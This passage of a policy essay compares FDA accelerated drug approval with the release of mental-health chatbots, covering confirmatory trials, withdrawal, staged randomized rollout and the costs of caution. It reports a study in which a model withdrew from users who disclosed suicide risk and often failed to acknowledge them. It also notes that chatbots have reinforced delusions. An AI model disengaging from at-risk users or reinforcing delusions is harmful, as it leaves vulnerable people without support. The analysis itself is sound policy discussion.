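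The FDA also accepted weak confirmation. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer drugs that got accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The agency gave 63% of them regular approval, although only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. So at least a fifth of the 46 got regular approval without showing a clinical benefit, though longer or larger studies might still find one. Many of the regular approvals relied on how long patients went before their cancer grew, which is often a surrogate too. Similarly, a chatbot company could use one satisfaction survey to confirm the results of another.

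In 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over confirmatory trials. The agency can now set enrolment targets, a protocol and a completion date (FDA Law Blog, *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough*, 2025). It can also require a trial to be under way before approval, but its guidance on what "underway" means, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), is a draft. Makers must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year.

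Withdrawal has become faster. Before the reform, the FDA needed 30 months to remove Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, after its maker contested the decision. Under the new powers, it removed Pepaxto, a cancer drug, in seven months. In two analyses of cancer drugs, the average time to withdrawal also fell from more than nine years to between three and four. But the analyses cover many years before the reform, and recent averages are bound to look short because a drug approved in 2020 can't yet have taken nine years to leave the market. Their results on confirmation conflict. The time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years in the study that AACR describes, but fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years in an analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, which covers a longer period.

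The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include large drug companies, says that the FDA's accelerated approval pathway is largely working as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to Newsmax's *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals* (2026). Precision AQ's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* offers some support for this. Of the 291 approvals it covers up to 2025, the FDA had verified the benefit of 60%, makers had withdrawn 14%, and 26% were still pending. However, the agency's standard for verifying a benefit can be low.

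Accelerated approval doesn't expire by itself, however, so the FDA has to act to remove a drug, usually against the wishes of people who want it. In 2025, after several patients died of liver failure, the agency demanded that the maker of Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, stop shipping it. Patients and parents protested, and the agency let treatment resume for those who could still walk. Similarly, OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 but restored some access after users protested.

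An automatic deadline would avoid some of this pressure, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues report objections that it would leave the FDA no room for judgement when results are ambiguous, and that regular reviews would take staff the agency doesn't have. They now favour reviewing groups of drugs where the evidence is most uncertain. A chatbot company could similarly set a deadline for a decision rather than for automatic withdrawal, and have an outside body judge any request for more time.

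The most useful lesson for chatbot companies is to start the trial before launch. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that drugmakers finished confirmatory trials sooner when they began them before approval. One likely reason is that patients are less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug without one. The problem would be worse for a chatbot anyone can open on a phone, so the company needs to assign people at random while it still controls who has access.

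Chatbots also change faster than drugs. Makers of FDA-designated breakthrough therapies that fulfilled their confirmatory requirement took a median of 27.6 months, according to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for about 21 months. If each new model received new credit, a company could keep postponing the deadline by releasing new models. The credit should therefore apply to a specific claim, such as that the chatbot relieves depression, and keep its original deadline when the company releases a successor.

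The review should cover harm as well as benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that a drug's side effects often show up before its benefits do. Chatbot users may instead feel comforted at first and become isolated later.

### What caution costs

All these safeguards can delay a release, and if the benefits are real, the delay harms people too. Suppose the hypothetical model would have 100 million users and a study of it takes two years. If the model averts 8 severe harms per million users a year and causes 4, holding it back during the study leads to 800 more severe harms than releasing it. If it averts none and still causes 4, releasing it leads to 800 more than holding it back, so either mistake would do the same amount of harm.

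Daniel Barron of Harvard Medical School argues in the Academy's volume that dwelling on hypothetical risks has always held up innovation. He cites an 1843 essay in which Nathaniel Hawthorne worried that replacing open fires with iron stoves would ruin conversation. Barron would rather ask whether a particular tool lowers patients' depression scores by a certain date at a certain cost. This is good advice about speculative fears for society. But chatbots have already reinforced delusions, and a fall in average depression scores doesn't rule out rare deaths.

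One clinical psychologist told Cooper and colleagues that cancer researchers accept that some patients may get worse, explain this risk to patients and let them choose. The psychologist thought stigma made mental health researchers more hesitant. Clegg likewise describes missed opportunity as a harm that people sometimes overlook.

Too much caution can also affect how a chatbot talks with users. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one general-purpose model seemed to withdraw from users as they disclosed more risk factors for suicide, and often failed to acknowledge what they had said. The study examined only replies, so it can't show whether anyone would have come to harm, and the model's behaviour may have had causes other than caution. But a release rule that counts only harms would do nothing to discourage that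 behaviour.

Being equally careful about both errors means applying the same standard of evidence to harm and benefit, and recognizing that which estimates are cautious depends on the decision. In the example, the worst case for launching the model is a balance of −6. The worst case for withdrawing it is that it was averting 20 harms and causing 2, so users lose a net benefit of 18. A company that withdraws a model because the balance could be −6 should also consider that it could be +18.

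Benefit estimates still warrant closer scrutiny, because companies usually gain from releasing a model and their mistakes will tend to favour release. The remedy is to correct the estimates, by choosing outcomes in advance and giving outsiders access to the data, rather than to give an averted death less weight than a death the model causes. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one may still want to give averted deaths less weight, but that is a moral argument and doesn't depend on how good the evidence is.

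Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, proposes in the Academy's volume that developers test these tools in stages, as drug companies do, starting with small safety studies, then trials against active treatments, then studies in ordinary use. At the last stage, a company can limit both errors by releasing the model to a random subset of users. With 100 million potential users, it could give the model to either 10 million or 90 million of them for a year. Both options compare a group of 10 million with a group of 90 million, so the company would learn about as much from either.

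If the central estimates are right, though, the small release leads to 360 more severe harms than a full release would, and the large one to only 40 more. If the model prevents no severe harms, the large release leads to 360 more than no release, and the small one to 40 more. The company should therefore choose the large release only if it has good evidence that the model helps. If it has only a survey of satisfied users, it should start with the 10 million, or with fewer if the upper estimate of harm is above the ceiling.
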